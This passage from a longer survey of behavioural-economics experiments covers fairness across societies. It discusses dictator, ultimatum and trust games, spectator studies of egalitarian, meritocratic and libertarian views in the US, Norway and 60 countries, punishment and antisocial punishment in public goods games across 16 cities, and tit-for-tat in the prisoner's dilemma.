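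The dictator game supports the last part of this account, because dictators in market communities gave more even though recipients couldn't refuse. The researchers also controlled for each population's lowest acceptable offers in their analyses of the other two games, and the effects of purchased food and religion didn't change. Those effects should have shrunk if people in market communities offered more only because their neighbours were quicker to punish.

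People in the smallest and least market-based societies in the study tended to give less and punish less. This also counts against the idea that people are fair to strangers by mistake, treating anonymous partners as neighbours because humans evolved in small groups where they knew everybody. If that were the whole explanation, people who still live in small groups should be at least as fair to anonymous partners as city dwellers are.

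Binmore's view that people bring their everyday habits into the game fits better. Dealing fairly helps a trader keep customers, and the trader might continue out of habit in a game that has none. So the link between markets and fairness doesn't show whether people have learned to value fairness or only to practise it. The design of the games may even have strengthened the link, because they used cash and an anonymous partner, which people in many places associate with markets rather than with family or village life. For example, a Hadza hunter who gives an anonymous partner little money may still share meat generously.

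Neither study can show that markets cause fairness, because fair societies may find it easier to build markets, or something else, such as stable government, may encourage both. To settle this, researchers would need places where markets arrived for reasons unrelated to how fair people already were. Henrich and colleagues came closest by using distance from markets among the Tsimane, Au and Gnau, since a village's position on a river has little to do with its residents' generosity. Distance didn't predict how proposers behaved in any of the three groups. These tests were small, and a village two days from a market may share the norms of one close to it. But they are the only evidence in either study that bears directly on cause, and they don't support the theory that markets make people fairer.

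Markets also can't explain differences between industrial countries, because almost everyone in them buys almost all of their food. Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled ultimatum game experiments from many countries and found that responders' behavior differed between regions of the world but proposers' behavior didn't. With one exception, standard measures of national culture didn't explain the differences. The pooled experiments mostly used students. At least for proposers, the large differences appear when researchers compare people who live by trade with people who produce their own food.

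## Whether the situation or the society decides what counts as fair

The second study of fifteen populations found a gap of 21 percentage points between the highest and lowest average gifts in the dictator game. Other experimenters have changed the situation within a single population, and some of them shifted behaviour by more than that.

### Earned money and the option to take

In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had American students compete in a quiz for the role of dictator. The winners gave less than students who got the role by chance. In another version, not even the experimenters could find out what each dictator gave, and nearly two thirds gave nothing.

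In 2002, Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had dictators earn the money by answering exam questions. When the experimenters handed out the money instead, fewer than 20% of dictators gave nothing. Among dictators who had earned it, between 70% and 80% gave nothing, and about 95% did when they were also fully anonymous. These dictators may have thought the money was theirs by right, which is a view about fairness, or they may have been glad of an excuse to keep it. The increase under anonymity suggests that some of them were worried about how they looked.

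John List, an economist at the University of Chicago, varied the options available to players in a 2007 experiment. Both players had $5, and one player, the dictator, had another $5 to keep or share. In the ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something. When they could take all $5, only 10% gave anything and more than 40% took the full amount. Nicholas Bardsley found that the option to take also reduced giving in Britain.

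This is hard to reconcile with the Fehr–Schmidt model. In that model, someone who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing shouldn't want to take a dollar either, so adding the option to take shouldn't change their choice. The behavior makes more sense if dictators want to avoid the meanest choice available. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the ordinary game, but it looks fairly decent when the dictator could have taken the other player's money. Still, people don't take all they can. When both of List's players had worked for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took.

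Who earned the money also matters when the other side can respond. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma Depends on Players' Contributions*, Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2017) had 200 British adults build up a sum with a computer opponent before dividing it. Overall, the players accepted only 25% of offers that gave them a tenth of the money and 99% of even splits. They accepted unequal offers of every size more often when the opponent had contributed more than they had. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also defected less often when the opponent had contributed more than when they themselves had, and least often when both had contributed the same amount.

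In the ultimatum game, the players' contributions depended on which ovals they happened to uncover on a screen, and the experimenters had fixed the results. Players still treated these finds as giving them a claim to the money. They also knew that their opponent was a program, so they may have been applying a rule they use with people.

Bland and colleagues also describe an experiment that paired students in Norway and Germany with students in Uganda and Tanzania. All the students earned money by typing words, and when they divided the earnings, they gave more weight to what each person had produced than to need or nationality.

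### Naming a game and describing the other player

Experimenters can change how much people cooperate without changing the payoffs. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that they called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the "Community Game" and about one third in the "Wall Street Game". The researchers had picked students whom others in their residence thought especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but those reputations predicted almost nothing about who cooperated.

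Players can infer from a game's name what others will probably do as well as what is right, so the name could affect both people who like to return cooperation and people who follow norms.

A game's name suggests different things to people who grew up in different places. The anthropologist Lee Cronk ran 50 trust games with Maasai men in Kenya. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. For half of the games, he added one sentence saying that this was an *osotua* game. *Osotua*, literally "umbilical cord", is a relationship between partners who owe each other help when one is in real need. Players sent and returned less in the *osotua* games, and the first players expected less back.

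When Cronk mentioned *osotua*, a relationship built on generosity, Maasai players in a trust game sent less and expected less back. This fits the relationship well, because *osotua* partners are supposed to ask only for what they need, and they don't keep accounts or invest in each other for a return. The usual reading of a trust game would be that the players had become less trusting and less generous.

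The Ik of northeastern Uganda were once a standard example of a selfish society. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived with them in the 1960s and described them in a widely read book as unfriendly, uncharitable and loveless. In *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020) found that the Ik shared food, water, beer and money between households all year round, and thought it right to share more in the hungry season. A severe famine struck during Turnbull's stay, and the researchers argue that people had lost the physical capacity to help each other. If so, the famine could explain why the same society looked selfish then and ordinary later. However, a linguist who worked there in 1983 thought that much of Turnbull's account was wrong.

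The researchers also gave 120 Ik adults about a day's wage each, in twenty coins, to divide with an anonymous member of their community. There were 30 players in each of four versions:

- In the plain version, players heard nothing else about the other person. They gave 23% on average.
- In the second, they heard that the other person was in need, perhaps old and hungry.
- In the third, the experimenter first asked them about the earth spirits, which many Ik believe bring trouble to people who don't share.
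- In the last, they heard both.

Only the players who heard both gave significantly more than those in the plain version. The researchers estimated the effect at 0.346 in a regression. If that is in standard deviations, as such figures usually are, it is about 20 percentage points, almost as much as the gap between the highest and lowest of the fifteen populations.

That estimate is rough because it compares two groups of 30 people who happened to be in their villages when the experimenter came. The versions also differed in more than wording. Money for a needy person really went to an elderly Ik, so players had a new reason to give. Players may also have guessed from the question about spirits what the experimenter hoped to see.

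### Three views of a fair share

None of these experiments makes clear whether dictators changed their minds about what was fair or only about how much fairness mattered to them. Suppose Mia weaves 20 baskets and sells them for $3 each, while Leo weaves 40 in a town where baskets happen to sell for only $1. Together they earn $100. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) distinguish three views of how they should share it.

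| View | Which inequalities are fair | Mia's share | Leo's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | None | $50 | $50 |
| Meritocratic | Those due to work, but not to luck | $33 | $67 |
| Libertarian | Those due to work or luck, if nobody broke the rules | $60 | $40 |

The same bargain therefore has three fair divisions, one for each view, and only one of them is an even split. This disagreement did not show up in the older games because they gave two strangers a windfall, which all three views favour splitting evenly.

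If Mia decides the division herself, her choice won't show which view she holds. In the model of Almås and colleagues, a person who takes y out of a total X, and thinks that m would be fair, has a utility of

y − β × (y − m)²/(2X)

Here β measures how much the person cares about fairness (a different β from the one in the Fehr–Schmidt model). The best choice is y = m + X/β, so someone with a β of 5 takes $20 more than they think fair. If Mia takes $70, she could be an egalitarian with a β of 5 or a libertarian with a β of 10.

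Researchers can avoid this problem by using spectators, who divide money between two other people and get none of it themselves. Spectators have no selfish reason to favour either person, so how they divide the money should show what they think is fair.

### The United States and Norway

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, used this method with 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, chosen to represent the adults of each country. The researchers hired workers online, paired them up, and provisionally gave one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. Each spectator then decided the final payments for one pair.

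The researchers assigned each spectator at random to one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the second, the money had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had decided again, but each $1 given to the other worker cost the winner $2. The table shows how many spectators gave both workers the same amount.

| Situation | United States | Norway |
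|---|---|---|
| Luck | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Luck, with costly redistribution | 58.1% | 76.0% |

The situation affects the share of equal splits more than the country does. Replacing luck with productivity lowers that share by 38 percentage points in the United States and 43 in Norway. The two countries differ by 25 points under luck and 20 under productivity.

By the researchers' main measure, however, the country matters at least as much as the situation. This measure is the difference between the two workers' incomes divided by their total, so it is 0 for an equal split, 0.33 for $4 and $2, and 1 when one worker gets everything. For two people it is the same as the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Replacing luck with productivity raises it by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.16 in Norway. Americans chose more inequality than Norwegians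 by about 0.20 under luck and 0.25 under productivity. The two measures give different results because many spectators who stopped splitting equally still gave the less productive worker something.

The cost of redistribution raised the inequality that spectators chose by only 0.01 in the United States and 0.05 in Norway, although equalising the incomes destroyed a third of the money. Part of the reason is that libertarians face no trade-off, since leaving the lottery winner with $6 is both the fairest choice in their view and the cheapest.

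Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers couldn't tell which view any particular person held. They could still estimate how common each view was, because chance had decided who faced which situation:

- Egalitarians are the share who split equally even when one worker had been more productive.
- Libertarians are the share who left everything with the lottery winner.
- Meritocrats are the share who favoured the more productive worker, minus the share who favoured the lucky one.

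The subtraction gives the share of meritocrats because libertarians favour the better-paid worker in both situations, while meritocrats do so only when productivity decided the pay. About 85% of Americans divided the money unequally when productivity decided the pay and about 47% did when luck decided it, nearly always in favour of the better-paid worker. The difference, about 38%, is the share who cared where the inequality came from.

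| View | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Unclassified | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Americans and Norwegians are about equally likely to be meritocrats. They differ mainly at the extremes. Americans are twice as likely to be libertarians, and Norwegians are more than twice as likely to be egalitarians.

These categories only roughly capture what the spectators thought was fair. The spectators never learned how much more productive the better worker had been, so a meritocrat who guessed that the two had been nearly equal might split the money equally and be classified as an egalitarian. Someone who left a lottery result unchanged might have disliked it but felt that it wasn't their place to interfere.

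### Fairness in sixty countries

The same group of researchers then repeated the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. These countries hold 80% of the world's population, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) report the participants' choices in *Fairness Across the World*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026.

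The polling company Gallup surveyed a representative sample in each country in 2018. Spectators again decided for real pairs of online workers, one of whom had $6 and the other nothing, with the sums adjusted to local prices. They could leave the money alone, move a quarter of it, or split it equally. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Fairness Across the World* (2019), a computer randomly assigned each spectator to the luck, productivity or costly version, with about 20,000 people planned for each.

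Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) presented an early version of the results under the same title. Replacing luck with productivity as the reason for the inequality raised the average inequality that people chose by 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, while making redistribution costly raised it by 0.05. The situation therefore had a large effect worldwide, but only when it changed the reason for the inequality.

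Countries disagreed mostly about luck. The next table shows how some of them ranked among the 60 in those early results. In the first two columns, a rank of 1 means the most equal choices. In the last column, it means the largest difference between luck and productivity.

| Country | Equality when luck decided | Equality when productivity decided | Effect of productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
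| Canada | 2 | 42 | 1 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 7 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 58 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

Canadians were among the most willing to undo a lottery result but were also fairly willing to let the better worker keep more. The source of the inequality mattered little to people in Bangladesh, India and China, for different reasons. Bangladeshis chose the most equal divisions of any group when productivity determined who earned more, which suggests that many of them are egalitarians. People in China accepted a lot of inequality whatever its cause. According to AlphaGalileo, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance.

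Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that the meritocratic view is most common in the West and the libertarian view is most common in China and India. Almås and colleagues found that richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats, with a correlation of 0.62 between that share and the logarithm of national income per person. But people in Egypt, Jordan and Turkey respond more strongly to the source of inequality than people in the United States do, so meritocracy isn't simply a Western idea.

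People also left more inequality in place in countries with more actual inequality, and the same was true of regions within countries. People's views may shape their institutions, or people may come to accept whatever they grow up with, or they may want to believe that their society is fair. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all its random variation was within countries.

The differences between countries may partly reflect how people understood the task. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and see a purpose behind every event, so a lottery may not seem arbitrary to them. Inattention could also make a country look less meritocratic, because people who ignored the explanation, or always left the money alone, would have answered much the same whether luck or productivity had decided who got it.

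Small differences in design can noticeably change a country's figure, so comparisons between countries are safer than any single number. In the first study, productivity raised the inequality that Americans chose by about 0.20. In the second, the United States had the eleventh largest effect among 60 countries, which almost certainly puts it above the world average of 0.26. Spectators in the second study had three options instead of seven, and a different company recruited them.

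In a follow-up study of how early these differences begin to matter, *Acceptance of inequality between children* (2025), Cappelen, Falch and colleagues had adults in China and Norway decide how to reward pairs of children. Tungodden says that Chinese adults accepted inequality due to luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none. If adults treat small children this way, the children could learn the local view very young, but the experiment measured only the adults' views.

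### Disagreement within countries

People in the same country often disagree about what is fair, so these national averages do not represent shared views. Based on the American and Norwegian figures above, two randomly chosen Americans have about a 25% chance of holding the same one of the three views, as do an American and a Norwegian. For two Norwegians, the chance is 33%. Knowing that someone is American therefore does little to predict whether another American will agree with them.

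In both countries, conservatives chose more inequality than other people did. Almås and colleagues found that, averaged over the three situations, American conservatives chose inequality of 0.51 and other Americans 0.40, while Norwegian conservatives chose 0.32 and other Norwegians 0.19. Both gaps are smaller than the one between the countries, and Norwegian conservatives chose less inequality than Americans who weren't conservative.

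Some groups care about different things than the rest of their country. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) studied American MBA students, many of whom will presumably go on to run companies. Strict meritocrats were rarer among these students than in the general population, and the students responded about ten times as strongly to the cost of redistribution. So the finding that people care little about efficiency may not hold for those who set pay and prices.

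A person's view can also change. Most Norwegian fifth-graders in the studies that Almås and colleagues review were egalitarian, but from seventh grade on, the meritocratic view was most common. Teenagers from poorer and less educated families were more likely to be egalitarian. In another study, people who had been unemployed became less willing to recognise that someone had earned their money. People who had lived through war in Georgia and Sierra Leone favoured more equality, but only for members of their own group.

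People who share a view of fairness can still disagree about whether their society is fair. Two meritocrats, for example, may disagree about whether the rich earned their money. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide think luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. In *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (2022), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues found that people in many countries are sharply divided over whether the rich got rich by being selfish. Those who think so are more likely to call inequality unfair and to want more redistribution.

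### Do games predict what people do elsewhere?

If a quiz or a new name can change behaviour so much, a game may reveal little about how people behave outside it. Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that laboratory experiments could make people look kinder than they are, because participants know that someone is studying them, think harder than usual about right and wrong, and choose from a strange and narrow set of options. In an earlier experiment, List found that dealers in sports cards repaid generous offers with better cards when they knew that a researcher was watching. In the real market, dealers who didn't expect to see the buyer again hardly did so.

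Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested the dictator game on the streets of Las Vegas. At a bus stop, a man secretly working for them gave a stranger some casino chips, saying he had no time to use them. Another man, also working for them, stood nearby. Nobody shared any chips with the second man, even when the first had suggested that they could. People who were told that it was an experiment gave about as much as players do in a laboratory.

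This is strong evidence that a 25% gift in the laboratory doesn't measure how much people give to strangers, but weaker evidence that people are selfish. Few people think that a stranger at a bus stop has a claim on their good luck, whereas an experimenter who asks them how to divide the money suggests that the recipient does have a claim. On the norm view, the two situations may fall under different rules.

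Elsewhere, games seem to make people look less generous than they are. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that the Ju/'hoansi, recent foragers in southern Africa, gave rather little in the dictator game although they share constantly in daily life. She called the game "a social and cultural vacuum". Townsend and colleagues say much the same about the Ik, who normally share in public with people they know. Cash is also scarce there, and people may need it for medical treatment. Levitt and List's concern that people give more when they are watched can't explain a bias in this direction.

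Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist, replied to Levitt and List that results usually agree when researchers design a laboratory task to match a situation outside the laboratory. Others have looked at whether individuals behave consistently in games and elsewhere. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner sent former players apparently misdelivered letters containing money, and those who had been generous in the dictator game were more likely to send the letters on. But when Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared several games with a range of helpful acts in 2019, how people played explained very little of who helped.

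The spectator experiments predict behaviour outside the experiment somewhat better, at least in politics. In both the United States and Norway, people who left more inequality between the two workers were more likely to oppose equalising incomes in society. Across the 60 countries, Almås and colleagues also found that fairness views help explain how much governments redistribute. Support for redistribution may be the kind of behaviour such games predict best, because dividing money between two strangers is more like supporting a tax policy than sharing one's own food, and people give up nothing by answering a survey.

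## Whether punishment protects cooperators in every society

Contributions in a repeated public goods game probably fall because many people contribute only if others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to build. They had a reason to answer honestly because one randomly chosen member of each group had to contribute according to their answers.

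Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% would give nothing no matter what the others did. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average.

Suppose three players each contribute what the rest of the group averaged in the previous round, while the fourth never contributes. The three start by contributing 18 tokens each. Each then sees an average of (18 + 18 + 0)/3 = 12 and contributes 12, which lowers the next average to 8. The last column of the table shows a group with no free riders, in which everyone contributes 80% of what the others averaged.

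| Round | Each of three matchers, with one free rider | Each of four who give 80% of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

A single free rider is therefore enough to ruin cooperation among three willing contributors, but cooperation can also decay without one. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students answer the same questions and play ten rounds in changing groups. They concluded that contributions would fall even if everyone were a conditional cooperator, because people only partly match each other's contributions. Real contributions fall more slowly than in the table because people only partly adjust their expectations to what they last saw.

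The experiments with computer partners showed that some of this matching may come from habit or confusion instead of fairness. Contributions decay whatever the reason for matching, because the arithmetic is the same.

### How punishment stops the decay

In the ordinary public goods game, a contributor can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let 112 Zurich students target individuals. After seeing what each group member had contributed, players could pay to assign punishment points to any of them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

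Some students stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while others changed groups every round. Among those who changed groups, contributions fell almost to nothing without punishment. When punishment was possible, these students contributed an average of 58% of their tokens, two to four times as much as they did without it. Across both arrangements, groups that could punish kept average contributions at 50% to 95%.

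People in the changing groups probably didn't fine free riders for their own later gain. The chance of facing the same three people in the next round was less than 0.05%, so when a free rider behaved better, almost all of the benefit went to others.

### The same game in sixteen cities

The students in Zurich mostly fined free riders. Herrmann and colleagues tested whether students elsewhere would do the same by running the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class. They played the four-person game described at the start in fixed groups, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. A point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target, who never learned who had assigned it.

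In every city, students spent tokens to punish people who had contributed less than they had, and the amount they spent differed little between cities. In Boston, for example, students spent about 1 token on punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.7 on someone who had contributed at least 11 less. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, where students paid to punish someone who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but students in Muscat and Athens spent about as much on it as on punishing free riders.

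The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in nine of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

With punishment, contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. They rose in 11 cities, though the evidence is weak in some of them, and did not change significantly in the other five. Without punishment, students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston, and students in Melbourne gave the least of all, so the lower contributions with punishment don't show that students in those cities were simply less cooperative.

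Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Fines were also less effective at getting low contributors to give more in these cities, perhaps because people who expect to be fined for contributing have little reason to give more. Seoul is a partial exception, since its students punished antisocially more than most but still contributed a lot.

Low contributions might have caused the antisocial punishment rather than the reverse. In the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished, students already contributed less in the cities where antisocial punishment later became common. But even among groups that started at the same level, those with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions later. Contributions were about 2.2 tokens lower for each additional point of average antisocial punishment, or 1.3 tokens lower when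 comparing groups within the same city. These comparisons control for how much each group punished free riders.

Herrmann and colleagues used two scores for each country to see what might explain the differences between cities. The first, for norms of civic cooperation, came from surveys asking how justified it is to evade taxes, cheat on benefits or dodge fares. The second measured the rule of law, including how far people trust the police and courts. Students punished free riders more and high contributors less where civic norms were stronger. They also punished high contributors less where the rule of law was stronger, but their punishment of free riders showed no clear difference.

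This suggests that private punishment works best where public enforcement also works, and is a poor substitute for it elsewhere. The evidence is limited despite the number of students, because the 16 cities are in only 15 countries. Antisocial punishment was also more common in less individualistic countries, and 15 countries are too few to tell which of several related features matters. Larger communities punished more in the second study of fifteen populations, but community size is unlikely to explain the differences between these cities' students, because they all lived in cities.

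### Why people punish high contributors

The Fehr–Schmidt model explains fines for free riders but not fines for generous people. A player who contributes 10 tokens earns 10 more than one who contributes 20. If the first player pays a token to take three from the second, the gap grows from 10 to 12. No player in the model would pay for that, because players either dislike being ahead or don't mind it.

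For most cities, Herrmann and colleagues favour revenge as the explanation for why players punish high contributors. High contributors are the most likely to fine free riders, so a free rider who has just been fined may suspect them and fine them in return. When all the cities are combined, players did punish equal or higher contributors more after being fined themselves.

The pattern is less convincing city by city. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) points out that in the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, the link with earlier fines was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. The link was also significant in Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where there was little antisocial punishment.

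The same paper reports an experiment with 192 students at the University of Haifa. Some stayed in one group, while others never met the same person twice and so couldn't take revenge on whoever had fined them. Both sets of students spent about the same amount on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This spending didn't depend on whether they had paid a fine in the previous round. The comparison is weak because it rests on 18 fixed groups and five sessions of changing groups, but the results aren't what we would expect if the students were punishing out of revenge.

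Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, also removed the opportunity for revenge, by having students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey play a single round with punishment. They expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey but found slightly more in the United States and Britain. If the differences between the 16 cities came from feuds that build up over ten rounds, they should disappear in a single round, as they did here. This supports revenge as the explanation for those differences and conflicts with the Haifa result.

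However, Weber and colleagues mention earlier one-round experiments in which Russian students punished high contributors and Swiss students hardly did. In their own experiment, they analyzed only 80 to 106 students per country, and each punishment point took two tokens from the target instead of three. Revenge probably explains some antisocial punishment, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause.

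Another possible motive is resentment of do-gooders. A generous player can make others look stingy, or arouse suspicion, much as large offers did among the Au and Gnau. If resentment were the main motive, the most generous players should be punished most. In most of the 16 cities, however, players who contributed more received less antisocial punishment. In Haifa, though, students spent more on punishing people whose contributions were further from their own, whether higher or lower. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* also cites a study by Parks and Stone in which groups saw high contributors as breaking a norm and wanted to exclude them.

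A third motive is rivalry. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target. Someone who wants to finish ahead of the others therefore has a reason to fine everyone, whatever they contributed. This fits another finding of *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, that most players in the 16 cities who fined high contributors also fined low ones. In Boston, 10% of players punished both and 4% punished only high contributors. In Athens, 55% punished both.

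The authors instead call these players "norm-keepers" and suggest that some societies have a norm of contributing a middling amount, which people enforce by punishing anyone who gives more or less. The players who punished both ways did contribute about half their tokens. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making a fine cost the punisher as much as the target. A rival would then gain nothing by fining someone, but a norm-keeper might still pay to do it. Players who fine people for contributing the same amount as themselves are also more likely to be rivals, because a norm-keeper would have little reason to punish someone who gave what they gave.

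Antisocial punishment, as defined, also includes fines between players who are both nearly free riding, such as when someone who contributes 2 tokens fines someone who contributed 3. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the 16-city data and found that higher contributors consistently received less punishment. Free riders sometimes punished cooperators, but they punished other free riders more often. Some of the free riders who punished may have been trying to get others to contribute, which Herrmann and colleagues also consider possible. So even in a city with a lot of antisocial punishment, players may still be fined less if they contribute more.

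### Expectations differ more than willingness to cooperate

Weber and colleagues also asked students the questions Fischbacher and colleagues had used. Conditional cooperation was the most common response in all four countries, and about equally common in each. Students in Morocco and Turkey matched others somewhat less closely, giving about 0.29 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, compared with 0.44 in the United States and Britain.

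The larger difference was in what students expected of others. In a simulation based on their data, differences in expectations explained 37% of the gap in contributions between the two pairs of countries, and differences in willingness to cooperate explained 14%. Moroccan students were the most pessimistic. Turkish students' expectations in the game without punishment did not differ significantly from those of American or British students.

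The option to punish raised contributions from 7.9 to 10.4 tokens in Britain and from 7.1 to 8.1 in the United States, but had no significant effect in Morocco or Turkey. Students in all four countries punished free riders to a similar extent, but American and British students were more likely to expect it. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on whether people expect free riders to be punished. The 16-city data support this, because much of the rise in contributions among cooperative players came in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished.

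These results favour the norm view over the view that societies differ mainly in how much their members care about fairness. People who are equally willing to cooperate can behave differently because they expect different things of each other, and such expectations are part of Bicchieri's definition of a norm. But pessimism about strangers could equally come from experience of being cheated, as Binmore would expect, and one round with students can't show its source.

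### When punishment makes a group poorer

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group worse off. In the 16-city game, each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, while each punishment point reduces them by four. Each point therefore has to lead to almost 7 extra tokens of contributions, possibly spread over later rounds, to make up for the loss.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online to play a public goods game. They ran 360 versions, half with punishment and half without, and varied features such as group size, the number of rounds and the cost of a fine. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

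In the first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set, which repeated each version several times, average earnings fell less, and the fall could be due to chance. Within that set, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. Whether players could talk to each other best predicted how punishment affected earnings, and several other features mattered only in combination.

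This experiment varied the rules, not the country, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the differences between cities that all used the same rules. It does show that a city's result might change under different rules. For example, students in Athens might have used punishment better if they had been able to talk first.

People in different societies also disagree about which kinds of punishment are acceptable. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* (Eriksson, Simpson and Vartanova, 2021) describes a study in 57 societies that showed people an animation of someone taking everything left in a common pool. People in richer societies approved more of gossip about the offender and less of physical confrontation. An anonymous fine is neither gossip nor physical confrontation, so students may have had no familiar rule for when to use it.

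### What happens to someone who contributes generously and punishes free riders

A person who contributes all 20 tokens and fines free riders can do well in one group and badly in another. Suppose this newcomer joins three people who contribute 18 tokens each, the Boston average. The newcomer earns 0.4 × (20 + 54) = 29.6 tokens and has little reason to fine anyone. If the other three contribute 5.7 each, as in Athens, the newcomer earns only 14.8, less than the 20 that everyone would have if nobody contributed. Fining each of the others one point costs the newcomer 3 tokens, leaving 11.8. If all three retaliate with a point each, the newcomer loses another 9 and ends up with 2.8.

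The others might respond to the fines by contributing more, and even in Athens not everyone would retaliate. But the newcomer can't count on fines working in Athens just because they work in Boston, and a generous contributor who keeps punishing there could lose more to punishment than to free riding.

A person's city is also a rough guide to how their group will behave. In the 16-city data, a group's first-round contributions and its use of punishment account for 60% of the variation in later contributions. Adding the city raises this only to 67%. Someone who has seen a group play a few rounds therefore has much of the information they would get from knowing its city, as well as information specific to that group.

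## When a fair agent can be exploited, and what prevents it

A cooperative agent is easiest to exploit when it cannot refuse, it will never meet its partner again, nobody else will hear how the partner behaved, and the partner can predict that it will give in.

In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players have a reason to cooperate only if they are likely enough to meet again. Someone who cooperates in a game played only once therefore depends on the other player's goodwill, unless that player's future partners will hear what happened.

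The power to refuse matters even between people who meet every day. Responders in the ultimatum game have this power, unlike recipients in the dictator game, but it is useless if the proposer knows the responder won't use it.

An agent also needs to see what the other side is taking. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models one player who claims resources and another who sees the claim only unclearly before accepting or contesting it. The risk of conflict rises as the view gets less clear, even though each player knows exactly what the other wants. Repetition can deter greedy claims if the claimant knows what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder knows.

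### Forgiving mistakes without inviting defection

In the most common research version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The best known strategy for repeated play is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the next champion was a more forgiving version, followed by a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift.

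Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies it in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake, which may leave them both defecting. However rare the mistakes are, the players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

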